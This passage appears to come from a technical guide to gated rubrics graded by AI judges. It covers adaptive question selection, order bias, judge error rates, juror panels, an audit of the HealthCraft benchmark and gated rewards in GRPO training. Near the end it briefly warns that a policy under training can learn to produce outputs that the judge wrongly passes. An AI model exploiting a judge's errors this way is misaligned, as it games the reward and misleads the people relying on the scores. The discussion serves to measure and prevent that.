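| 1 | difficulty 0, wrong "no": grade 3 at most | difficulty 0, wrong "no": θ = −0.53 |
| 2 | difficulty −2, "yes": grade 2 or 3 | difficulty −1, "yes": θ = −0.23 |
| 3 | difficulty −1, "yes": grade 3, stop | difficulty 1, "yes": θ = 0.35 |
| 4 | | difficulty 2, "yes": θ = 0.94 |

The halving search treats the first answer as certain, so it never returns to the upper half of the scale. Its two correct answers are consistent with the mistake, so they don't reveal it. The adaptive estimate treats each answer as evidence that may be wrong. After two questions, the estimate is close enough to the middle that a question with difficulty 1 is the most informative one left, and the "yes" to it starts to correct the error.

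Recovery takes extra questions, and after four the estimate is still well below 2.5. A designer who prefers halving can use one of the saved requests for a check. In this example, asking the fifth gate after the search ended would have produced a "yes" that contradicts the "no" at the fourth.

### Starting later and testing in blocks

Examiners who give one-on-one intelligence tests usually start older children partway through the questions, which run from easy to hard. They credit the skipped questions if the child gets the first few right, and work backwards if not. A rubric designer can do the same when nearly all of a model's outputs pass the early gates. Starting at the fourth of seven gates saves three requests for every output that passes that gate.

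A starting rule counts the easy questions it skips as passed, just as the stopping rules discussed earlier count unasked hard questions as failed. Assuming a pass is reasonable when the skipped question is an easier version of a later one, but not when it is a veto, since passing a hard question doesn't show that an output avoided a rare and serious fault.

A multistage test adapts after each block of questions instead of after each question. Everyone answers the same first block, and the score on it determines whether the second block is easy or hard. The digital SAT, an American college admission test, works this way. With a rubric, the judge might first answer four questions of medium difficulty. If the output passed at least three, the judge would then answer four harder questions, and otherwise four easier ones.

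Blocks reduce the time an AI judge spends waiting and make it less likely that one wrong answer sends an output the wrong way. The judge can answer all the questions in a block at the same time, so an eight-question test split into two blocks involves one wait instead of up to seven. If the judge gets 10% of answers wrong and its errors are independent, routing on a single question goes wrong 10% of the time, while routing on the majority of three questions with the same correct answer goes wrong 2.8% of the time. The benefit is smaller if the judge tends to make the same mistake on all three.

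### Adaptive testing of language models

So far, adaptive tests for AI have mostly selected benchmark tasks to estimate how capable a model is, not how good one of its outputs is. They can draw on hundreds or thousands of questions.

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) estimated question difficulties from the results of 102 language models, then tested six others at many points during their training. To measure validity, they predicted a model's rank on one benchmark from results on another that tests the same ability. The table shows how many places off the predictions were on average.

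| Questions per benchmark | Random questions, percentage correct | Random questions, estimated θ | Adaptive questions, estimated θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

With ten questions, estimating θ instead of counting correct answers accounts for more of the improvement than adaptive selection does. By 500 questions, adaptive selection adds almost nothing to validity, but it still makes results steadier from one point in training to the next. It also helps avoid mislabelled questions, which tend to discriminate poorly. In 100-question tests, adaptive selection included a mislabelled question about once every 100 tests, while random selection included an average of 0.75 per test.

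The number of questions needed for a given precision varied during training. For one model on HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday reasoning, it rose from about 20 early on to more than 80 midway. A test of fixed length would have used more questions than necessary early on or been too imprecise midway.

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ATLAS, which uses a stopping rule of this kind. ATLAS estimates question parameters from more than 3,000 models, picks each next question at random from the five most informative, and stops when the standard error falls below a threshold. On HellaSwag, it used 41 of 5,600 questions on average, and its estimates of θ differed from those based on the full set by 0.157. With 100 randomly chosen questions, the difference was 0.240.

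Loosening the threshold made little difference on two of the benchmarks, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA. Every ATLAS test has at least 30 questions, and the average test on these benchmarks was exactly that long at both looser thresholds, so the minimum length, rather than the precision rule, determined when testing stopped.

The advantage also depends on what the tester wants to know. On TruthfulQA, ATLAS estimated θ with less error than 100 random questions did (0.064 against 0.103), but the random questions estimated the percentage correct slightly more accurately (an error of 0.021 against 0.023). *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, warns that an adaptive subset may no longer represent the whole benchmark, so scores from the subset need a suitable correction.

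Later results on safety benchmarks also show large gains from adaptive selection on short tests and small gains on long ones. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), score estimates from ten adaptively chosen questions had 18% to 34% less error on three benchmarks than estimates from ten random questions. With 50 questions, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

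All these methods depend on past data. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) notes that adaptive selection usually needs questions with known parameters, which a new benchmark may not have. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) gets them from earlier runs of the agent under test. Parameters can go out of date. When Li and colleagues estimated them only from models released before May 2024 and tested later models, the average error in θ on one benchmark rose from 0.084 to 0.126 at the strictest threshold. Hofmann and colleagues point out that if no earlier model solved a set of questions, the method can't rank them by difficulty, so it needs regular updates as models improve.

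### Why a short rubric gains less

A rubric for one output rarely has enough questions to choose from. The rubrics that Rao and Callison-Burch used to compare research assistants averaged 14.3 questions per task, less than half the minimum length of an ATLAS test. With a = 1.5, even a perfectly matched question provides only 0.5625 units of information, so reaching a standard error of 0.3 takes at least 20 questions. A test that stops at that standard error would therefore use every question in a typical rubric without reaching it.

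Rubric questions are also often specific to one prompt, so there are no earlier answers from which to estimate their parameters. For a rubric with five gates, an adaptive test could save at most a few requests per output, and the delay from waiting for each answer before choosing the next question may outweigh that saving.

Selecting questions by information doesn't work for vetoes, because an adaptive test would ask a rarely failed veto last or not at all. If 99.9% of outputs pass a veto with discrimination a = 1.5, the information from asking it about a typical output is about 0.002, roughly 1/250 of what a well-matched question provides. The designer has to exempt vetoes and applicability gates from this selection and use the information rule only for questions that measure degrees of quality.

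### Adaptive selection of rubric questions

Yazdani and colleagues choose rubric questions adaptively for a group of answers rather than a single one. During training, the model writes eight answers to each prompt. After the judge answers a question about all eight, the method updates its estimate of each answer's quality and picks the next question with the most total information across the group. Because all eight answers are judged on the same questions, their scores stay comparable. A small network predicts each question's difficulty and discrimination from its wording, so the method works on rubrics with no earlier data.

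With 21% of the questions skipped, the training signal had an average correlation of 0.95 with the signal from a flat sum over the full rubric. In a harder test, the method could ask only half as many questions as usual. The resulting model satisfied nearly the same share of criteria as a model trained on a flat sum of all the answers (within 0.1 percentage points), but its share was about 1.7 points lower than that of a model trained on θ estimates from the full rubric. That model's training also kept updating the question parameters, so the skipped questions may not explain the whole gap. Each condition had only one training run.

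Other methods shorten the rubric in advance. *CalibratedRubric* selects one fixed set of questions for comparing systems, giving less credit to a question if others in the set already cover the same range of quality. On financial decision tasks, it needed 49 questions to reach a target correlation with the ranking from a separate set of questions, while random selection needed 131. On evidence-reasoning tasks, it needed 28, against 51 for random selection. But it would discard a veto question that no tested system failed.

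*Health-SCORE* (2026) selects rubric questions by relevance instead. A judge rates from 1 to 5 how well each question fits the medical prompt, and only highly rated questions count towards the score. This works like an applicability gate that depends only on the prompt. It can remove a question about children's doses when the prompt is about an adult, but it can't check whether a particular answer recommended a drug.

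*SemTree* (Gao, Ding and Sun, 2026), which comes from work on rule enforcement, is the closest thing to an adaptive test for a single text. It builds trees of questions that a judge can answer with "yes", "no" or "unknown". At each fork, it picks the question that most reduces uncertainty about the final decision, based on 5,243 example cases. One test asks whether a written rule applies to a person's situation, with four possible decisions. Over 8,276 cases, the judge answered 2.99 questions on average and the decision was right 67.7% of the time. The same judge was right 68.2% of the time when it decided in one step, so the tree's advantage was that a reviewer could see which answer led to a mistake.

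The order also depended heavily on the judge. When this judge answered the questions in a tree built for a different judge, the tree was right only 47.9% of the time. Rebuilding the tree from this judge's own answers raised that to 64.4%, even with 12 questions to choose from instead of 20. On one question, the original judge answered "yes" for 199 of the 5,243 example cases and never answered "unknown", while this judge answered "yes" for 2,156 and "unknown" for 1,244. A designer who changes judges should therefore expect to reorder the gates as well as recheck them.

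### When the order changes the answers

The order of the questions affects which ones the judge answers. If several questions share one prompt, it can also change the answers. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) had six open-weight models score stories on six criteria and news summaries on four, from 1 to 5. They put all the criteria for each task in one prompt and rotated them so that each appeared equally often in every position.

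A criterion's position had a statistically significant effect in 58 of the 60 combinations of judge and criterion. The average gap between a criterion's best and worst positions was 0.21 to 0.53 points, depending on the judge and the dataset, and the largest gap was 0.80. A similar shift on yes-or-no questions could move borderline outputs across a gate, but this part of the study didn't test yes-or-no criteria.

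In six of 12 comparisons, averaging scores over different orders brought the judge closer to human ratings than repeating one order the same number of times. In the best case, the correlation rose from 0.20 to 0.29. Random orders did about as well as balanced ones. A cascade is meant to reduce the number of questions the judge answers, but averaging over orders would require the judge to answer every question several times.

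Sending each gate as a fresh request removes this effect, since the prompt contains no other criteria. If the judge works through the gates in one conversation, each gate's position affects its difficulty, so the designer has to re-estimate pass rates after every change of order.

Even when each question is sent in a separate request, the order of the possible answers can affect the judge's choice. Xu and colleagues gave judges one criterion with a list of described scores and found that each score's position in the list affected which one the judge chose. For five of the six judges, this bias was weakest with three or five options and stronger with two or nine. With two options, the most biased judge's preference for one position was equivalent to choosing it about 59% of the time instead of 50%. Designers can check whether a gate's pass rate depends on answer order by swapping "yes" and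 "no" in the prompt for a sample of outputs.

Judging each criterion in a separate request may matter less than these shifts suggest. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared this method with judging the whole rubric at once, using three language models as judges on 5,003 judgments with human labels. The main findings about accuracy and shared errors held with both methods. Using separate requests also raised the cost far less than the number of requests.

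The same study tested a cheaper kind of judge, called a decision model, which returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no explanation. One of these, Jev, answers every question about an output in a single request. Its judgments cost about 6 cents in total, compared with about 20 dollars for the most expensive of the three language models. In 27 comparisons with the language models, Jev was significantly more accurate in four, mostly on yes-or-no questions, and significantly less accurate in four, all on graded scales.

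A designer can also run such a model first and send only the answers it is uncertain about to a language model. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, this improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, so the main benefit is lower cost.

At these prices, skipping questions saves almost nothing. A designer whose rubric suits a decision model can therefore collect every answer and apply the gates in the scoring formula. Since all the questions then share one request, the designer should shuffle their order for a sample of outputs and check that the answers stay the same.

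## Measuring how judge errors pass through the gates

In a flat sum, one wrong answer from the judge changes the score by that question's weight. In a cascade, a wrong "no" can lower the score by several grades, because the output also loses credit for every later gate. Anyone auditing a gated rubric needs two error rates for each gate. The false-fail rate is the share of outputs deserving a "yes" that get a "no", and the false-pass rate is the share deserving a "no" that get a "yes".

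### From one gate to several

Suppose an output deserves a "yes" at all four gates of a cascade, and the false-fail rate at each gate is 5%. If the errors are independent, the chance of full marks is 0.95⁴ = 0.81, so about one faultless output in five loses marks. With ten vetoes and a false-fail rate of 3%, 1 − 0.97¹⁰ = 26% of faultless outputs wrongly get zero. A flat sum of the same ten answers would give faultless outputs an average score of 0.97, and a score below 0.9 only about 3% of the time.

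The earlier a wrong "no" comes, the more it costs:

| Gate with the wrong "no" | Chance of stopping there | Grades lost | Average loss per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 4 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 4.8% | 3 | 0.143 |
| 3 | 4.5% | 2 | 0.090 |
| 4 | 4.3% | 1 | 0.043 |

Halving the false-fail rate at the first gate would save 0.09 of a grade per output, while halving it at the last gate would save 0.02.

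The more gates an output should fail, the less likely false passes are to give it full marks. With a false-pass rate of 10%, an output that should fail three gates gets full marks at most once in 1,000 times, because the judge has to miss all three faults. An output with a single fault gets full marks one time in ten. A wrong "yes" raises that output's grade from 0 to 4 if the fault is at the first gate, but only from 3 to 4 if it is at the last. Errors at early gates therefore change the grade more, whether they are false passes or false fails.

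Opposite errors also cancel in a flat sum. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* measures a judge's leniency as its average total minus the correct total. If a judge wrongly passes two of ten equally weighted questions and wrongly fails another two, its flat sum is correct and its leniency is 0. In a cascade, the same four errors could give the output a grade of 0.

All the probabilities above assume that errors at different gates are independent. Without that assumption, the share of faultless outputs that pass all ten vetoes could be anywhere from 70%, if no output gets more than one error, to 97%, if the errors always fall on the same outputs. When errors cluster, more faultless outputs pass, but so do more bad ones. If the judge misses faults mainly in fluent prose, for example, a fluent output with three faults may pass almost as often as one with a single fault.

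Error rates also vary from output to output, so an average error rate understates the errors on borderline outputs. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026), a panel of models voted on whether code was correct. When the vote was close, the panel rejected 33.7% of the correct code, compared with 7.5% otherwise, and accepted 53.6% of the incorrect code, compared with 39.1% otherwise.

### How often judges get one question wrong

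The error rates in these examples are realistic for good judges. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models with human labels on 2,458 yes-or-no criteria, some for research reports and others for long transcripts of coding agents at work. It scored each judge by balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on criteria that deserve a "yes" and its accuracy on those that deserve a "no". The best model on reports scored 94.7%, and a different model was best on coding, with 89.4%. Human labellers scored 94.5% and 90.5% against the final agreed labels, so the best judges were about as accurate as people. Newer models may do better, but judges may do worse on a working rubric that still contains ambiguous criteria, which the researchers had removed.

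If the best coding judge were as likely to fail correct work as to pass faulty work, only 64% of faultless outputs would pass four gates. But judges often make one of these errors more than the other, and which one can change with the task. On coding, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional conditions as requirements, while Claude Opus 4.7 tended to overlook missing steps. On research reports, GPT-5.4 was more permissive than Claude Opus 4.7.

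Batching criteria matters more for long outputs than the previous section's evidence suggested. When Peng and colleagues put four or five criteria about a coding transcript into one request, every model they tested became less accurate, often by ten points or more. On research reports, the changes were small and mixed.

A judge can have high accuracy even if it passes almost everything. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models to check feedback that other models had written on 366 faulty school programs. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge with exactly those rates would be right 90.7% of the time, while one that always answered "valid" would be right 92.5% of the time. The newest of these models date from 2025, but designers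 should check later judges for the same pattern, because a gate that used such a judge would let most faults through.

### When an examinee must pass every part

Examiners have studied the same problem in courses where students must pass several exams separately. Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger (2015), in *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*, analysed the results of 147 medical students in Heidelberg who had to pass two written exams and a practical one. Each exam was reasonably reliable, with a coefficient above 0.75. They used a statistical model to estimate how many students truly met the standard in all three subjects and how often the exams would classify students correctly.

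About 2.3% of the students fell short of the standard. The exams would fail 82% of them and 3% of the competent students. Because there were far more competent students, only 36% of those who failed would be students who had fallen short of the standard. Kappa was 0.49 between the decision and the student's true standing, and 0.47 between the decisions from two equivalent sets of exams.

Part of the reason is the usual one, that the least reliable exam controls an all-must-pass decision, while an average pools all the questions into one longer and more reliable test. But kappa between equivalent versions of the individual exams was 0.33 to 0.41, so the combined decision was more consistent than any single exam. Möltner and colleagues attribute the low values mainly to the low failure rate. When few students fail, most of those who do are close to the pass mark, where a little luck changes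 the result.

The method they used comes from *A General Method for Estimating the Classification Reliability of Complex Decisions* (Douglas, 2007). In that paper's simulations, adding up the scores worked well under almost all conditions. Rules that require passing every test often gave the opposite results to rules that require passing only one. Combining closely related tests made decisions more reliable, which favours gates that measure similar things.

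Adding up scores achieves this reliability by letting a good practical exam make up for a failed written one, which a veto is meant to prevent. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations, therefore limits its gates to all-or-nothing failures. Failing any gate sets both of the benchmark's scores to zero, and the paper notes that a gate on a matter of degree "would equate one miss with twenty".

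The Heidelberg students could also retake each exam twice. If their knowledge stayed the same, the share of competent students who ultimately failed would drop from 3.5% to 0.2%, but only 47% of the students below the standard would fail. Similarly, if a judge is rerun after a "no" and any later "yes" is accepted, fewer good responses fail and more bad ones pass.

### Requiring jurors to agree

A designer can use several judges, or jurors, at a gate and choose how to combine their answers. Suppose each juror has a false-pass rate of 20% and a false-fail rate of 5%, and their errors are independent.

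| Rule at each gate | False passes | False fails | Faultless outputs that pass four gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One juror | 20% | 5% | 81% |
| Two jurors, both must answer "yes" | 4% | 9.8% | 66% |
| Two jurors, one "yes" is enough | 36% | 0.3% | 99% |
| Three jurors, majority decides | 10.4% | 0.7% | 97% |

Requiring both jurors to answer "yes", as Veys and colleagues did at their last two gates, reduces false passes but increases false fails. The majority rule seems to reduce both kinds of error, but this depends on the jurors making their errors independently.

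Independence is a poor assumption for language models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors, φ, was 0.391. The number of independent votes that k such judges are worth is

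effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

which gives 2.18 for the nine judges. However many judges join the panel, it can't exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, far below the 99.99% that independence predicts. People disagreed about many of these items, but Kohli found that shared difficulty explained only 6.8% of the shortfall.

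If the two jurors in the table had errors correlated at 0.391 among good outputs and among bad ones, requiring both to answer "yes" would give a false-pass rate of 10.3%, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. The second juror would still reduce false passes, but by much less. The false-fail rate would be 7.9% instead of 9.8%.

Repeating one judge adds even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between votes in juries that used a single Qwen3 model. Peng and colleagues found that nearly all the benefit of repeated votes came from the first three to five, since repetition only averages out random variation. Using different models worked better in their study, where the errors of three top judges overlapped by only 16% on reports and 21% on coding. But if overlap means the share of errors that two judges have in common,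 independent judges with similar error rates would overlap by only about 4% and 7%.

The number of "no" votes needed to reject an item can matter more than the number of judges. With a simple majority of their 14 judges, Jain and colleagues caught 19.2% of invalid feedback. When they instead rejected any feedback that at least four judges called invalid, they caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of valid feedback. They needed human labels to choose the threshold of four.

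Disagreement between judges also helps decide what a person should check. In *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), four judges checked whether replies satisfied individual criteria. They matched the human labels 96.6% of the time when all four agreed, but the majority was right only 69.5% of the time when they disagreed. Having two more models review the judges' reasons raised that second figure to 85.4%. Sending split decisions at an important gate to a person will therefore probably help more than adding a fifth judge.

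### HealthCraft

Dent (2026), in *HealthCraft*, tests AI agents in a simulated emergency department, where they read and change patient records using 24 software tools. The benchmark has 195 tasks and 2,255 yes-or-no criteria, of which 515 are safety-critical. Each safety-critical criterion is a veto:

reward = 0 if the run fails any safety-critical criterion; otherwise, criteria satisfied / all criteria

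A run passes only if it satisfies every criterion, safety-critical or not. Each model attempted each task three times.

| Result | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that passed | 24.8% | 12.6% |
| Tasks passed on all three attempts | 13.8% | 3.1% |
| Runs that failed a safety-critical criterion | 27.5% | 34.0% |
| Average reward | 0.634 | 0.546 |
| Runs that passed, multi-step tasks only | 1.0% | 0% |

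There are 33 multi-step tasks, so the last row amounts to one pass in 198 runs. Dent attributes this collapse to the safety vetoes, because one slip at any of many decision points sets the reward to zero. But the pass rule alone could produce almost the same result. The agents satisfied about 40% to 60% of the criteria on these tasks. If each task had 12 criteria, roughly the benchmark's average, and an agent had an independent 60% chance of satisfying each one, 0.2% of runs would pass even without a veto.

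This benchmark paper has a single author, a physician, and leaves comparing the judge's verdicts with other physicians' to future work. It describes its own errors in detail. After Dent fixed six software bugs from earlier versions, Claude's average reward fell from 0.730 to 0.634 and GPT-5.4's rose from 0.264 to 0.546, although the models and the rubric had not changed. Dent made the fixes together, so their separate effects are unknown.

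An AI judge grades 63.5% of the criteria, with GPT-5.4 judging Claude and Claude judging GPT-5.4. The paper reports a kappa of 0.553 for the judge but describes the sample inconsistently. The main text describes 100 runs graded twice, while an appendix describes 100 criteria that the same judge graded three times each, with 77.0% agreement. The appendix is more specific, and its breakdown by run length averages to the same 77.0%. If the appendix is right, the kappa measures only whether the judge agrees with itself. Neither description includes a human grader, so the kappa doesn't measure how often the judge is correct.

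A separate audit provides better evidence. Every tool call leaves an entry in a log, so Dent rewrote 44 of the judge's criteria as software checks of that log and applied them to the existing runs. The judge and the log checks agreed in 76.1% of 264 comparisons, with a kappa of 0.402. Of the 63 disagreements, 46 were invented passes, in which the judge answered "yes" but the log had no successful call of the required kind. Five of the six disagreements on safety-critical criteria were invented passes. In each, the judge missed a veto that the log check would have applied, so the reported safety-failure rates may be too low.

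Dent reports the overall agreement but not the two error rates. The agreement, the kappa and the judge's 79.5% pass rate imply that the log checks returned "no" about 87 times and that the judge passed about 48 of those cases. If the checks are right, the judge's false-pass rate was about 55% and its false-fail rate about 8%. Dent chose the 44 criteria because they were easy to turn into log checks, so these rates may not apply to others. The checks can also be wrong, and a program rather than a clinician classified the disagreements. Dent considers only ten of the checks safe to use in rewards for now. Those ten agreed with the judge in all six runs, so replacing the judge with them on those criteria would not have changed any verdicts.

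The original tasks mostly reward action, such as ordering a scan. Dent therefore added ten tasks in which the agent should hold back, for example by not scanning the head of a child with a minor, low-risk injury. In 60 trial runs, the agents satisfied 92.9% of all the criteria in these tasks, including 96.2% of those requiring restraint and 89.9% of those requiring action. The abstract mistakenly gives 92.9% as the pass rate for the restraint criteria.

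An agent that does nothing satisfies every "did not order" criterion, so a high average on such criteria is weak evidence of good judgment. These criteria can still catch dangerous mistakes. In four of six runs, agents started an insulin infusion for a patient whose blood sugar was normal. In two of six, they ordered a clot-dissolving drug for a patient whose stroke-like symptoms came from low blood sugar.

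### Testing a judge's consistency

Human labels are expensive, so it makes sense to check whether a judge gives stable answers before collecting them. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* proposes a two-phase audit whose first phase needs no human labels. The researchers create three trivial variants of the judge's prompt, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with a few words replaced by synonyms. The judge then rates the same samples with the original prompt and each variant.

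They fit the graded response model to these ratings. Each sample has one latent quality θ, whatever the prompt, while each prompt has its own discrimination and thresholds. Two measures come out of the model:

- Prompt consistency is based on how much θ varies among samples with the same rating. The researchers calculate that variance for each prompt, then divide its standard deviation across the four prompts by its mean. They accept values below 0.1.
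- Marginal reliability is the variance of the estimated θ values divided by that variance plus the average uncertainty of the estimates. They accept values above 0.7, meaning that at least 70% of the variation reflects differences between samples as this judge perceives them.

The second phase takes a judge that passes these tests and compares it with human raters. One measure is the judge's gap in median θ between the top-rated and bottom-rated samples, divided by the same gap for humans. The other is the distance between the judge's whole θ distribution and the human one.

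None of the seven models, all from 2024 and 2025, met both consistency thresholds on every criterion. GPT-4o met them for the relevance, consistency and fluency of summaries, but its prompt consistency for coherence was only 0.29. When models judged images, they were highly reliable (0.80 to 0.96) but very sensitive to prompt wording. When they judged conversations, detailed instructions made them less sensitive to wording, and they were more reliable with five rating levels than with three.

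Reliability was lowest, at 0.34 to 0.53, for a yes-or-no question about whether a reply in a conversation was understandable. It was borderline, at 0.70 to 0.73, for a yes-or-no question about whether the reply used the facts provided. A single yes-or-no answer carries little information about degrees of quality, so these values don't show that the answers were wrong.

In the second phase, nearly all the judges spread samples over a wider range of quality than people did. For summaries, the judges' θ still rose with the human ratings. For the visual quality of edited images, θ levelled off or fell as the human ratings rose, so the judges may have been assessing something other than what people see as quality.

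The audit covers rating scales and does not measure false passes or false fails. A designer can count how often a gate's answer changes when the wording does, and rewrite any gate whose answers change often before paying for human labels.

### Auditing the gates

The audit can start with a fully answered sample, like the one used to test the question order. Two people then answer the same questions separately, without seeing the judge's answers, and settle their disagreements. In the study by Peng and colleagues, two groups of labellers agreed on 90.4% of criteria. The work took about 500 hours, or 12 minutes per criterion. If the labellers can't agree on a gate, the designer should reword it before attributing errors to the judge.

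For each gate, the designer then reports the false-pass and false-fail rates separately, with confidence intervals. These intervals are wide when samples are small. For example, three false fails among 60 outputs that deserved a "yes" give a rate of 5%, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 14%. If all four gates had that interval, the share of faultless outputs getting full marks could be from 55% to 93%.

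When outputs rarely fail a veto, the designer has to find or write some that do. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* used 210 short answers constructed so that the presence or absence of each required element was known in advance. Similarly, the designer can insert the forbidden fault into good outputs and count how many the judge still passes. Inserted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the false-pass rate for natural faults is probably at least as high.

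Kappa is a poor substitute for the two error rates. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

Suppose a judge and a person each answer a gate question for 100 outputs and agree on 92.

| Both "yes" | Both "no" | They disagree | Agreement by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 46 | 8 | 50% | 0.84 |
| 90 | 2 | 8 | 89% | 0.29 |

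The eight disagreements split evenly in both rows. In the second row, each grader answers "yes" 94 times, so they would agree on 89% of outputs by chance, which leaves little room to do better. In Dent's consistency check, runs of more than 40 turns had the highest agreement, at 92.0%, but a kappa of only 0.306. Runs of 15 to 40 turns had 72.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.542.

Dent calls this a known artefact of kappa, but the low value can also point to a real problem. In the second row of the table, at least one grader answered "no" for ten outputs, and both did for only two of those. At a veto, the "no" answers are the ones that matter. The counts for all four combinations of answers show this disagreement directly, unlike the 92% agreement rate or the kappa of 0.29.

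The error rates also make it possible to correct a pass rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula from 1978:

corrected pass rate = (observed pass rate − false-pass rate) / (1 − false-pass rate − false-fail rate)

If a judge has a false-pass rate of 30% and a false-fail rate of 10%, an observed pass rate of 50% is corrected to 33%. For a cascade, the designer can treat "full marks or not" as a single answer and measure its two error rates directly, which avoids assuming that errors at different gates are independent. The correction gives a pass rate for a batch but doesn't identify which outputs the judge got wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns against assuming that error rates measured on one model's outputs hold for another's. Error rates may also change during training, since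 a model can learn to produce the outputs that the judge wrongly passes.

To decide which gates to check most closely, the designer can multiply the number of wrong answers expected at each gate in a batch by the harm each one does, counting false passes and false fails separately. The result is often high for the first gate of a cascade, because almost every output reaches it and a wrong "no" there loses the most grades. It is also high for a veto on a dangerous action, even if the judge rarely gets it wrong, because of the harm from one false pass. If a log or a calculation can settle such a gate, software should answer it instead of the judge. If the gate requires interpretation, a person can review every "no" and a random sample of the "yes" answers, since a false pass at a veto leaves no other trace in the score.

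## Using a gated score as a training reward

When a judge scores a fixed set of outputs, its mistakes make the measurement noisier. In training, the score also shapes what the model writes next. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, point out that any systematic mistake becomes an incentive. The scoring rule also determines which improvements earn the most reward and how often the model gets a signal it can learn from.

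Most of the studies in this section train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which repeats four steps:

1. The policy, which is the model being trained, writes several responses to the same prompt, often eight.
2. The judge answers the rubric's questions about each response, and the scoring rule turns the answers into a reward.
3. Each response gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
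4. An update makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

If two of eight responses earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the two get advantages of 1.73 and the other six get −0.58. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Advantages depend only on reward differences within the group, so adding a point to every response's reward doesn't change them.

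### What a jump in the reward does

A gated reward jumps when one answer flips. With five joint requirements, a response that meets four earns 0 and one that meets all five earns 1. GRPO can still train on this reward in small steps because it doesn't use the slope of the reward itself. The policy samples its responses, and a small update changes their probabilities slightly, so the expected reward changes smoothly. For example, if the chance of meeting all five requirements rises from 0.50 to 0.51, the expected reward rises by 0.01.

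The harm comes from sparse rewards. If a policy meets each of five independent requirements half the time, it meets all five in one of 32 responses on average. The chance that a group of eight contains no such response is (31/32)⁸, or 78%, and those groups receive no reward and so provide no training signal.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all five | Groups with identical rewards, joint requirement | Groups with identical rewards, flat sum |
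|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.2% | 98% | 0.04% |
| 0.50 | 3.1% | 78% | 0.02% |
| 0.80 | 33% | 4% | 0.09% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 13% | 13% |

A joint requirement therefore works poorly as a training reward for a weak policy, but reasonably well for one that already meets most of the requirements. Sampling 32 responses per prompt instead of eight reduces the 78% to 36%, but takes more compute.

Rare rewards are also noisy. At pass rates of 0.5, the standard deviation of the joint reward is 5.6 times its average, compared with 0.45 times for the flat sum. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) argues for sums for similar reasons. A pass-or-fail check has two reward levels, while a weighted sum of five yes-or-no answers can have up to 32. Independent judge errors also partly average out in the sum.

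Judge errors at the jump in the score do not average out. When one response in a group of eight earns 1, its advantage is 2.65, the largest possible in a group that size. If 3.1% of responses deserve a pass, and the judge gives a single verdict on all five requirements and wrongly passes 5% of the responses that should fail, about 61% of the rewarded responses would not deserve the reward. Most of the largest updates would then teach the policy to repeat a mistake. If the judge instead answered the five questions separately, with a 5% false-pass rate on each and independent errors, the share of undeserved rewards would be 22%.

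### What a cascade teaches first

A cascade that rewards the policy for each gate it passes gives rewards far more often. With three gates and pass rates of 0.5, only 0.4% of groups of eight have identical rewards, compared with 34% if the policy is rewarded only for passing all three. But the cascade doesn't reward progress equally at each gate.

Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the chances of passing each gate, and assume they are independent. The score is a third of a point per gate passed before the first "no", so the expected reward is

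E = (p₁ + p₁p₂ + p₁p₂p₃) / 3

The incentive to improve at a gate is the rate at which E rises with that gate's pass rate:

| Gate | Incentive | Value when all pass rates are 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1 + p₂ + p₂p₃) / 3 | 0.58 |
| 2 | p₁(1 + p₃) / 3 | 0.25 |
| 3 | p₁p₂ / 3 | 0.08 |

A flat sum would give 0.33 for each gate. In the cascade, a small improvement at the first gate raises the expected reward seven times as much as the same improvement at the third, because it also lets more responses reach the later gates and score there. If the gates are equally easy to improve, the policy will learn the first one first, regardless of its importance. It would then learn formatting before substance if the first gate checked formatting.

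The incentives shift as training proceeds. Once the pass rates for the first two gates reach 0.9, the third gate's incentive is 0.27, and it approaches 0.33 as those rates approach 1. The first gate's incentive stays high, but a policy that already passes it 98% of the time can gain little more from it.

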